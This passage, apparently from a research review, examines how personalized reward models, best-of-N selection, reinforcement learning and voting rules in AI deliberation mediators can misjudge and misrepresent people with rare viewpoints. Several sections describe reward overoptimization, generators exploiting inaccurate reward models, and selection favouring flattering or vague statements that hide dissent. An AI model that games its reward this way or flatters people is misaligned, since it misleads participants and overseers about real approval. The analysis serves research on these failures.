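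Their evidence on minorities comes from one simulated user in a different version of Personal-LLM, which has eight users whose preferences each come from one reward model. The majority vote predicted user 8's choices only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model also predicted them poorly. A separate reward model trained only on user 8's choices fully captured the user's preferences, and a shared model with an embedding for each user partly captured them.

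That shared model appears to be essentially P-RLHF, and Dong and colleagues also conclude that VPL and GPO fail minority users, so the two papers largely agree about the individual methods. Their conclusions sound different because Dong and colleagues compare predictions for user 8 with and without personalization, while Zhao and colleagues compare predictions for minority users with those for everyone else. P-RLHF can greatly improve predictions for a user with rare tastes and still predict that user's choices less accurately than other people's.

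The papers also used very different amounts of data. Dong and colleagues had 333,000 samples for eight users, or about 40,000 each, while Zhao and colleagues' experiments used 20 training pairs per user. In the shrinkage formula with *k* = 20, a person's own evidence gets half the weight after 20 observations and 99.95% after 40,000. Having that many samples per user also makes it feasible to train a separate model for each one. Participants in a mediated discussion provide a paragraph and perhaps a few ratings, which is much closer to Zhao and colleagues' setting, although a mediator meeting someone for the first time has even less data.

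Only one of Dong and colleagues' datasets records real people's choices, which were between summaries of Reddit posts. They kept the five annotators who had contributed the most judgments. The majority vote matched each annotator's choices between 81% and 87% of the time, so none of the five counted as a minority user, and personalization helped little. Human data therefore don't yet support their claim about protecting minorities.

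### Real users in clusters

The main evidence against a large gap comes from real people. *P-GenRM* presents a reward model that reads three of a user's earlier choices, writes an analysis of what the user seems to value, turns this into weighted criteria and scores the responses. One of its tests uses PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies in conversations, many of them about values or controversial topics.

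The paper tests whether small groups got worse predictions by sorting the samples into clusters and averaging the clusters' accuracies, with every cluster counting equally. This average, called macro accuracy, was 65.2%, and accuracy over all samples was 65.3%. The clusters contain between 18 and 930 samples. If predictions had been much worse for the small clusters, macro accuracy would have been clearly lower than accuracy over all samples.

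The accuracies of individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. This is no more variation than chance would produce. Even if the model were equally accurate everywhere, the measured accuracy of a median-sized cluster, with 105 samples, would have a standard deviation of nearly 5 points.

Other models did show gaps on the same clusters. An ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data from the same benchmark, had an overall accuracy of 63.4% but a macro accuracy of 60.6%. SynthesizeMe, which describes each user in a written persona, had an overall accuracy of 63.7% and a macro accuracy of 61.5%. So the clustering captures some kind of rarity, and the new model seems to avoid the loss of accuracy that rarity causes in other models.

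The clusters can still miss rare users, and are most likely to miss those the model understands least, because the paper forms the clusters from the model's own written analyses. If the model mistakes someone with unusual preferences for a typical user, its analysis will describe a typical user, and the clustering will place the sample among typical users. Ten such samples, predicted with 30% accuracy, would lower the accuracy of a cluster of 930 from 65% to 64.6%, and the macro accuracy over all 50 clusters by less than 0.01 points.

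The clusters also group samples instead of people. Since the analyses change with the topic, one unusual person's samples may fall into several clusters. A small cluster may reflect an uncommon topic on which most people would agree.

A support rate would avoid these problems, but it is hard to calculate for PRISM. Simulated users can judge every pair, but PRISM's real participants judged replies in their own conversations, so there is no record of how other people would have chosen. A simpler improvement would be to publish the accuracy for each user, which would show whether it falls well below 50% for some people, regardless of which cluster they were assigned to.

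Low accuracy for a real person could partly reflect that person's inconsistency. People sometimes contradict their earlier choices, and Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. Someone with a rare viewpoint may dislike both options and choose almost at random between them. In that case, part of any measured gap would come from inconsistency that no model could predict. Researchers could estimate that part by asking people to judge some pairs twice.

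VPL and GPO also have problems outside simulations. On PRISM, with a base model of 8 billion parameters, they reached 58.3% and 57.3% accuracy, while an ordinary fine-tuned reward model reached 63.3%. These are averages over all users, so the two methods may do worse more because they fail to use information about people in general than because they handle minorities badly.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

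The Habermas Machine's small reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) attributes this mainly to fine-tuning on human preference data for the task. Prompted general-purpose language models like Gemini may still know more about unusual views than a small reward model, because their training covered far more text.

*P-GenRM* includes results for a newer model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. On PRISM, o3 predicted 56.3% of choices correctly with a basic prompt and 63.9% with a more elaborate one, which had it describe the user and derive criteria before scoring. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 65.3%, only 1.4 points above o3 with the elaborate prompt, and models released since may have closed that gap. With the elaborate prompt, o3's macro accuracy was about half a point below its overall accuracy.

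More information about a person does not always improve predictions much. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions and asking it to answer new questions as them. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 Americans and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes.

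Accuracy here is one minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The results for accuracy and correlation were as follows.

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
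| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic choices to demographic facts such as age, religion and party barely improved the model's accuracy. The correlation compares people on the same question, so it measures how well the model predicts who will agree more than others. It improved with more information, but 0.20 is still weak.

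The accuracy measure favors a model that predicts the typical answer. A model that answers 5 for everyone scores 0.83 for a person who answers 4 or 6, but only 0.33 for someone who answers 1. The twins' answers also varied less than the real participants' answers, roughly as we would expect from shrinkage. Both facts suggest that people with extreme answers got worse predictions than the average of 0.748 implies. Peng and colleagues list "representation bias", meaning that twins represent some demographic groups better than others, among five distortions they observed.

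Earlier results looked better. Peng and colleagues note that twins built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people predicted those people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them later. This ratio accounts for human inconsistency, but it can be high simply because many people give the same answer. The prompts might also explain some of the disappointing results. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) argues that accuracy depends on how a prompt organizes a respondent's answers as well as on how many it retains.

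Good predictions for a population do not guarantee good predictions for its members. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), researchers adjusted language models to give unbiased population estimates for a US health and nutrition survey, but predictions for individuals remained poor. The models could not distinguish between two people with the same demographic profile, however different their tastes or circumstances. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also warns that matching aggregate results does not show that simulated respondents preserve individual answers or relationships within subgroups.

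Identity labels can introduce errors of their own. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants. They asked each model to answer as a member of one of 16 groups, such as women or people with impaired vision. They checked whether its answers were closer to what members of the group wrote about themselves or to what outsiders wrote when imitating them.

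For questions about life as a member of the group, Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity on each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. But the highest count, 23, was for White people, so belonging to a small group cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn from texts in which the people who mention a group by name are often outsiders. For instance, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see images of the border.

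They also found that the models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' members did. They attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text, much as common choices dominate a reward model's loss. Making the output more random reduced the flattening but did not remove it. All four models are now old. A mediator that shows the model a participant's own words also relies less on demographic labels, though the problem could return if the mediator adds a demographic profile to make up for a short opinion.

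*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry benchmarks in which language models are less accurate for narrower target segments. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the scores of general reward models with the survey answers of different demographic groups. How well the scores matched people's opinions varied by model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much the same for every model. Switching to another general reward model is therefore unlikely to change which groups' opinions are matched worst.

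However, demographic groups are only a rough guide to rare viewpoints. A middle-aged man from the largest ethnic group can hold an opinion that almost nobody shares, and good average accuracy for men like him would hide the errors in predicting what he approves of.

### Opinions and drafts from real discussions

Researchers have hardly checked whether predictions of how someone who wrote an opinion will judge a draft group statement differ in accuracy between common and rare views. The clearest gaps come instead from simulated users choosing between chatbot replies. The PRISM results come from real users making the same kind of choice, and the digital twins answered survey questions.

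Tessler and colleagues found that outnumbered members influenced the Habermas Machine's winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this holds only on average across the experiments. The finding also cannot show whether the reward model misjudged members whose views were rare in its data, because it concerns the content of the winning statements, not the accuracy of the predictions behind them.

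Support rates are hard to measure because they require many people's opinions of the same draft, and a mediator writes each draft for a single group. In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, for example, only the four or five members of that group rated it. Comparing their ratings shows only whether a member was outnumbered within the group. Auditors could ask a larger panel to rate a sample of old drafts. They could also estimate rarity from the text by counting how many training participants had written something similar. This would cost less, but it would miss people who hold a common opinion for an unusual reason and do not mention the reason.

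An audit may also have too few people with rare views to test. If 1% of Bakker and colleagues' 1,028 retained raters held rare views and each contributed ten pairs, an auditor would have about 100 pairs from ten people. The standard error of the model's accuracy on those pairs would be about five percentage points, and larger if the model repeated the same mistake for the same person. This sample would be enough to detect a gap like the ones in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, but not a gap of five points. The pairs would also have to be kept out of training, where the model already has little evidence about such people. An audit would therefore probably need to recruit people with rare views deliberately. If they also rated each draft twice, as Bakker and colleagues' participants did, the audit could separate the model's errors from the participants' own inconsistency.

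## How choosing the highest-scoring statement turns errors into misrepresentation

Accuracy tests count every wrong prediction equally, but a mediator only uses the draft with the highest score. It probably discards a draft that the reward model underrates, and is more likely to choose one that the model overrates, so the errors that reach the participants are mostly overestimates.

### Why the winning score tends to be too high

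Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are equally good and the estimates are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The highest estimate will still exceed the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options the average excess is 1.54, and with 16, the number of drafts in Bakker and colleagues' mediator, it is 1.77.

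Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lead to overestimation even when the options aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as high as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

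The effect weakens when one option is clearly better. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average excess falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this after a reader found an error in their simulation.

The effect also weakens when the errors for different drafts are similar. If a reward model scores all 16 drafts one point too high for some participant, the same draft still wins, because only errors that differ between drafts affect the choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that language models often produce many rewordings of a few basic answers, so 16 drafts may amount to fewer distinct options. More varied drafts give the mediator better options, but also more chances to pick one that it has overrated.

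### Each participant's share of the overestimate

A group score combines predictions of several people's approval, some less accurate than others. To see whom the errors affect, suppose that each predicted approval is the person's true approval plus an independent error with an average of zero, and that both follow bell curves. The *N* drafts are independent, and the mediator picks the one with the highest mean prediction, *G*. Approval is scaled so that each person's true approval has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across drafts.

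For any quantity *X* that averages zero across drafts, its expected value for the winning draft is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, G)}{\mathrm{SD}(G)}\; m_N$$

where *m_N* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal values, or 1.77 for *N* = 16. Choosing a high *G* raises everything that tends to be high when *G* is high, including the errors. Participant *i*'s error has variance *s_i*² and enters the mean with a weight of one over the group size *n*, so its covariance with *G* is *s_i*²/*n*. The expected overestimate for that participant is

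$$\text{overestimate}_i = \frac{s_i^2 / n}{\mathrm{SD}(G)}\; m_N$$

Within a group, only *s_i*² differs from person to person, so someone with four times the error variance gets four times the overestimate.

In an example group of five participants, true approvals are independent. The error variance is 0.25 for participants 1 to 4 and 1 for participant 5, whose view is rare. The variance of *G* is (5 + 4 × 0.25 + 1)/25 = 0.28, so its standard deviation is 0.53. The rounded results for 16 drafts are as follows.

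| | Participants 1 to 4 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval of the winner | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| True approval of the winner | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Overestimate | 0.17 | 0.67 |

With perfect predictions, everyone's true approval would have been 0.79. The noise lowers it by 0.12 for all five participants, including the four whose predictions are fairly good. Participant 5 is no worse off than the others, but the predictions make this person look like the most satisfied member of the group. If an organizer published the predicted approvals, the largest error would be for participant 5, whose approval the model predicts least reliably.

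Similarly, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that when an image generator is trained on several reward models at once, the less accurate ones are easier to exploit because the generator can raise their scores with superficial features.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining the estimates with prior expectations, a form of shrinkage. If the prior is right, this removes the average overestimate. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a prior would come from. In a reward model, they come largely from other people's choices. Shrinkage can therefore remove the overestimate for the average participant while making predictions more biased for someone with a rare viewpoint. Bias also affects the choice of draft differently.

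### When a prediction leans towards the rest of the group

Suppose the model predicts participants 1 to 4 perfectly, but its prediction for participant 5 is a weighted average of that person's own approval (25%) and the average approval of the other four (75%). The example uses the other four's average as the population average because it treats them as typical of the training data. In the shrinkage formula with *k* = 20, a person's own evidence gets a weight of 25% after about seven observations.

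In the sum of the five predictions, each of the first four people's approval counts once directly and another 0.19 times through the prediction for participant 5. Participant 5's approval counts only 0.25 times. The mediator therefore selects a statement as if the first four people had 4.75 of the five votes.

The table gives the expected approval for the winning draft out of 16 in two versions of the group. In the first, all five participants' approvals are independent. In the second, participants 1 to 4 agree about every draft, and participant 5's approval has a correlation of −0.5 with theirs.

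| | Independent: 1 to 4 | Independent: 5 | Opposed: 1 to 4 | Opposed: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True approval, if all predictions were perfect | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.71 | −0.49 |
| True approval, with the biased prediction | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.76 | −0.81 |
| Predicted approval, with the biased prediction | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.12 |

In the independent group, participant 5 loses more than three quarters of the benefit of selection, while the other four each gain a little. The chance that participant 5 likes the winning draft less than an average one rises from about 20% to about 43%. The group's average true approval falls only from 0.79 to 0.74, so an evaluation based on averages would barely show the problem.

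In the opposed group, the winner would have been 0.49 units worse for participant 5 than an average draft even with perfect predictions, because the other four participants agree with each other and outweigh participant 5. The biased prediction increases this gap to 0.81 units. Most of the harm therefore comes from being outnumbered, and an aggregation rule other than the mean would divide it differently.

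With accurate predictions, the mediator would have a record that participant 5 is unhappy with the statement and could report it as the view of four members out of five. The biased prediction instead puts participant 5 at +1.12, so the statement looks like a consensus and misrepresents participant 5 as someone who agrees with it.

The size of this effect depends on the assumptions. The 75% is invented, real predictions for the other four would have errors too, and real approval can't go above the top of the rating scale, such as seven on a seven-point scale. The direction of the effect is more robust, because it requires only that the prediction moves with the majority's approval more than the person's true approval does.

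### More candidates

Every figure in these examples is proportional to *m_N*, so generating more drafts magnifies all of them. For the opposed group with the biased prediction, the expected values are:

| Number of drafts | Group's average true approval | Participant 5, predicted | Participant 5, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.12 | −0.81 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.49 | −1.08 |
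| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.06 | −1.49 |

Participant 5's true approval falls with each increase in the number of drafts, while their predicted approval rises. An organizer who looked only at the first two columns would conclude that more drafts are better.

In this example, the group's average never falls. With real reward models it can, which is known as overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected texts using the smaller models, and checked the gold reward of the winners. For best-of-*N* selection, the results fitted the curve

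$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the winning texts differ from what the generator normally produces. It is 1.35 for 16 drafts and 2.43 for 1,000. The gold reward rises until *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls, even though the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *N* = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held for *N* up to 60,000.

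They attribute the two parameters mainly to different kinds of error. Independent noise reduces *α*, which makes the curve less steep. If this noise were the only problem, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall, as in the first five-person example. The decline, governed by *β*, comes mostly from texts unlike those in the training data, where the relationship between score and true reward no longer holds.

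More training data improved the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, so a rare viewpoint with little data could suffer in both respects. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance regardless of model size. A view held by 5% of Bakker and colleagues' raters would account for about 520 pairs, but the 2,000-comparison threshold does not apply directly because a personalized reward model also learns from everyone else's pairs.

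If each group had a curve of this form, the population average would have the same form, with *α* and *β* averaged over everyone. As an invented example, suppose that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.15 for 95% of people, and that *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3 for the other 5%. The 5% do best with about six drafts, and with more than about 150, the selected draft is worse for them than a random one. The population average keeps rising until *N* passes 40,000. A developer who tuned *N* on the average would go far past the point where selection started to harm the smaller group.

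A successor to this work relates the useful amount of selection to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more selection stops helping and may do harm. They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of log *M*, as predicted.

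For best-of-*N* selection, *K* is roughly log *N* − 1. The number of candidates worth generating therefore grows at a rate between the square root of *M* and *M*, depending on which of the paper's two bounds one uses. If people with a rare viewpoint supplied a hundredth of the comparisons and the model could learn about them only from those comparisons, it would be worth generating only a tenth to a hundredth as many candidates for them. In practice the gap should be smaller, since the model also learns something about them from other people's comparisons.

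Other evidence suggests that, for most people, 16 drafts may be well below the number at which giving a mediator more to choose from makes its choice worse. Bakker and colleagues found that participants preferred the selected statements to ones from the same fine-tuned generator without selection. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a ranking model trained on individual users kept choosing better texts as the number of candidates grew to 64 on all nine datasets, although four of the curves flattened between 16 and 32. General reward models benefited from more candidates on only one type of task. The paper measured quality by word overlap with a reference text and averaged the results within each dataset, so a decline for a few unusual users could go unnoticed.

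No published study appears to have measured these curves separately for common and rare viewpoints. Simulated users would make the test easier, because their true preferences are known for every text. A researcher could increase *N*, let a personalized reward model choose a text for each user, and plot true approval separately for users with low and high support rates. Testing a mediator would take more work, since real group members would have to rate the winning statements at several values of *N*.

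Ordinary accuracy figures cannot replace such a test because they come from typical pairs of texts, whereas selection depends on the few drafts with the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking calibration in this upper tail as a warning sign for best-of-*N* selection, and describes the check as a pre-deployment audit that needs independent ground truth. For a rare viewpoint, that ground truth would be ratings from people who hold it, which the training data lack.

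### Reinforcement learning against predicted approval

A developer can also use the predicted approvals to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes drafts, receives each draft's group score as a reward, and becomes more likely to write statements like those that scored well. After many rounds, it produces high-scoring statements directly.

Best-of-*N* selection limits how much more common a phrase can become. When the mediator chooses from 16 drafts, a phrase that appears in one draft in a million can appear in at most 16 winners in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make the same phrase appear in every statement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this is risky even when the reward model is accurate on average, because training concentrates on texts that the model overrates and may lead the generator to texts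 that were rare or absent in the data.

A penalty on KL divergence usually limits how far training can move the generator from its original distribution. In the ideal case described by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, training multiplies each text's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* now stands for the strength of the optimization. Suppose that the reward model overrates one draft by half a point for one member of a group of five, which raises the draft's mean score by 0.1. Compared with an otherwise equal draft, it becomes 1.1 times as likely when *β* is 1, 2.7 times when *β* is 10, and 148 times when *β* is 50.

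When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the gold reward again rose and then fell, this time along the curve *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its original behavior than best-of-*N* selection did, but when they compared the two methods at equal predicted scores, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early.

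They also estimated how much it helps to collect fresh human ratings during training and update the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, doing this *k* times raises the final gold reward by *βd* log *k*, because the reward model learns about the new kinds of text the generator has started to produce. Each round might add only a handful of ratings from people who hold a rare viewpoint, so the reward model could keep making the same mistakes about them while improving for everyone else.

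Earlier work cited in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning against a single shared reward model can amplify majority views and reduce the variety of responses, an effect called preference collapse. Personalized predictions should weaken this effect, but only as far as they distinguish people with rare views from everyone else. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personalized reward models may be easier to exploit than shared ones because they learn from limited feedback, but it does not measure this.

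More accurate predictions would not necessarily solve the problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every text correctly is always the best choice for best-of-*N* selection but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A model can rank texts correctly while giving them nearly equal scores, which leaves the generator little to learn from.

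Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, found differences of this kind between users. They trained simulated robots to move the way each of 12 or 100 scripted users preferred, such as at a certain speed. Some users' reward models were much harder to train against than others, and those users got poor results. The paper's method starts training for such a user from a robot already trained for someone else. In one test with 12 users, this raised average satisfaction from 0.34 to 0.51, and Kim and Choi attribute much of the improvement to users who had poor results under ordinary training. This is the closest existing test of what optimization does to individual users, but it groups them by how hard their reward models are to optimize, not by how rare their preferences are. Each user also got a separate robot, whereas the members of a mediated group must share one statement.

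### What the selected text may look like

Choosing the highest-scoring statement could favor vague wording. Halpern, Micha and colleagues show that, in an idealized case, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the preferences of people it cannot tell apart ranks texts by how often those people prefer them to a random alternative. Suppose that 40% of such people prefer draft A and rank C last, another 40% prefer C and rank A last, and both groups put a vague draft B second. The remaining 20% put B first and split equally over whether A or C comes second. B gets the highest score because 60% of people prefer it to A and 60% prefer it to C, although only 20% like it best.

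A vague statement may be a good compromise. The survey cites a classic criticism that such scoring favors bland options over distinctive ones, but that criticism is about voting rules and isn't based on observing mediators. A vague statement becomes a misrepresentation if it hides a disagreement. For example, a mild remark that smoking is a bad habit would hide one in a group that includes people who burn tobacco as part of a rite.

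The selected statement can also reject someone's position while repeating their reasons. Bakker and colleagues asked a group whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and the system used three participants' opinions. The first said yes, because slower driving would reduce pollution, save fuel, release fewer particles from tires and prevent deaths. The second thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some lower ones reduced in built-up areas. The third was mostly content with the current limits. The selected statement called the current limits appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near places like schools. It also called for more public education on speeding and its effects, such as those on fuel efficiency and pollution.

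The last clause keeps the first participant's reasons but attaches them to a proposal they had not made. Bakker and colleagues picked the example at random from divisive questions with three opinions, so they did not select it to show this pattern. But it is only one statement, and the example does not include the participants' ratings. The first participant may have welcomed the clause as a fair concession. The view is also common, so the reward model may well have predicted the reaction correctly. The generator was given all three opinions and could have added the clause without any influence from the reward model.

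Selection may encourage such clauses, though this is conjecture. A reward model might have learned that people approve of statements that mention their concerns, which is probably true on average. If the model weights the mention too heavily relative to the position the statement takes, a draft could be selected because it repeats a dissenter's words, even though it goes against what they want. This would matter most for rare viewpoints, because the model has little data on which positions people who hold them would accept.

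Flattering phrasing could work in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that reward models can favor longer responses and responses that tell readers what they want to hear. Gao and colleagues mention that some of their optimized generators produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In a mediator's statement, the equivalent might be an opening line that praises everyone's thoughtful contributions. Nobody seems to have measured whether selection makes such lines more common in group statements.

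Researchers could test for both the concession and the flattery by deleting the phrase from a winning statement, scoring the shortened version with the model, and asking the participants to rate both versions without telling them which one won. If the deletion lowers predicted approval much more than real approval, the model overestimated how much the phrase raised approval.

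## How the aggregation rule changes who bears the error

The aggregation rule turns the members' predicted approvals into one choice. Most of the examples so far used the mean, under which four members' approval can outweigh one member's dislike. Giving more weight to the least satisfied member could protect people with rare viewpoints, but the mediator has to identify that member from the same predictions, which are least accurate for those people.

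### From the mean to the minimum

Bakker and colleagues took their rules from welfare economics, where a social welfare function combines everyone's welfare into one number for the group. They used a family of functions with a single parameter, *α*, for aversion to inequality:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \begin{cases}\left[\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1\\[2ex] \sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i} & \alpha = 1\end{cases}$$

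Here *u_i* is the predicted approval of member *i*. With *α* = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, which economists call utilitarian. Low scores count for more as *α* rises. At *α* = 1 the result depends on the product of the scores (the Nash rule), and as *α* approaches infinity it approaches the lowest score (the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off member of society as well off as possible).

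The Habermas Machine instead holds a simulated election using the Schulze method. For every pair of candidates, the method counts how many voters prefer each one. A candidate that beats all the others in these comparisons wins. Organizations such as the Debian project also use this method, according to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018).

Sometimes there is no such candidate because the majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine voters prefer X to Y by 7 to 2, Y to Z by 6 to 3, and Z to X by 5 to 4. The method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest majority. The chain from X through Y to Z has strength 6, which is more than Z's direct majority of 5 over X. X's direct majority of 7 over Y is also stronger than the chain from Y through Z to X, which has strength 5. X therefore wins.

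### One misjudged member under every rule

Suppose five members would rate statement A at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale. The reward model predicts the first four ratings correctly but predicts 5.5 for the fifth member, because most people who write similar opinions would like the statement. All five would rate statement B at 5, and the model predicts this correctly.

| Rule | A, true | A, predicted | B | Choice from true approvals | Choice from predictions |
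|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (*α* = 0) | 5.20 | 5.90 | 5.00 | A | A |
| Product (*α* = 1) | 4.82 | 5.90 | 5.00 | B | A |
| Minimum (*α* = ∞) | 2.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | B | A |
| Schulze, votes for A over B | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | | A | A |

Any *α* above about 0.57 selects B under the true approvals, but no value of *α* selects B under the predictions, because each member's predicted score is higher for A than for B. Given these predictions, any rule that respects a unanimous preference has to choose A. A rule meant to protect the worst-off member cannot help someone whom the predictions do not identify as worst off.

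How much the error harms the fifth member depends on the rule. Under the mean or the Schulze method, this person would have received A even with perfect predictions, because the other four outweigh them. Under the product or the minimum, accurate predictions would have given them a statement they rate 5, but the error leaves them with one they rate 2. A person can therefore lose more from the model overrating their approval when the rule offers more protection.

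The predictions may also have an aggregation rule built in. Halpern and colleagues point out that when a Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish between people, it ranks texts by how often those people prefer them to a random alternative, which amounts to a classic voting rule, the Borda count. If the model cannot distinguish the fifth member from others who wrote similar opinions, that member's predicted ranking is in effect the result of a Borda election among those people, and taking the minimum across the group afterwards does not undo it.

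### When one uncertain score decides the outcome

The minimum rule can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose all five members would rate statement C at 6 and statement D at 5, but the model predicts 4 for the fifth member's rating of C. The lowest predicted rating is 4 for C and 5 for D, so the rule selects D. All five members, including the one the rule was meant to protect, get a statement they like less. Averaging the predicted ratings would still have selected C, by 5.6 to 5.

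*From Debate to Decision* (2026) includes a proof that explains why the mean is less sensitive. That paper averages several language models' probabilities for the possible answers to a question. If each model's probabilities are off by at most *ε_i* and its weight in the average is *w_i*, the leading answer's advantage shrinks by at most

$$2\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The same argument works for predicted approvals. With five equally weighted members, errors of up to 2 points in one member's predicted approvals shrink C's advantage by at most 0.8 points, so C, whose true lead is 1 point, stays ahead. The minimum rule doesn't divide these errors by the size of the group, so they can shift the advantage by up to 4 points.

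Shrinkage tends to hide a member's dissatisfaction, while noise can make a contented member look dissatisfied and so give the most influence over the choice to the person the model has the least data on. Too little data can cause either problem, and an organizer who sees only the scores cannot tell which has occurred.

The minimum rule also requires scores that are comparable between people, which Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee. In the invented scores for the house-price group, the draft that subsidizes housing if the budget allows has the highest minimum. Subtracting five points from all of participant 3's scores does not change the predicted choices, so the model could have learned either set of scores from the same data. But after the subtraction, participant 3 has the lowest score for every draft, and the minimum rule selects participant 3's favorite, the subsidy for people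 in work only.

Whether such a change matters depends on the rule:

| Change to all of one person's scores | Mean | Product | Minimum | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | No effect | Can change the winner | Can change the winner | No effect |
| Multiply by a positive constant | Can change the winner | No effect | Can change the winner | No effect |

The product rule also needs positive scores, so a mediator has to convert negative ones first, and the conversion method can affect the result.

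### What rankings remove and what they keep

The Schulze method uses only the order of each person's scores, so the model's scale doesn't affect how much influence a person has. It also limits the effect of a very inaccurate score, since each person has one vote in every pairwise contest.

A ranking still contains any mistake in the predicted order. If three members prefer one draft and two prefer another, predicting one majority member's preference backwards reverses the result. Ranking can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A predicted lead of 0.01 for someone with a rare viewpoint may be little more than a guess, but it counts as a full vote, the same as a well-supported lead of three points for someone else.

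Even correct ballots may not protect a minority in the group. Chooi and colleagues criticize the Schulze method because a slight majority can override everyone else. They also question independence of clones, a property for which the Habermas Machine's designers chose the method. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) describes this property as the requirement that adding similar candidates should not affect a voting rule. Chooi and colleagues imagine 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it, however many neutral ones the generator produces.

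One proposed standard is the proportional veto core, a concept from the 1980s that gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the alternatives to it. In a group of five with 16 drafts, each member can block their three least favorite drafts, because they prefer at least 13 others to each of those. In tests with voters simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that violated this standard by a wide margin.

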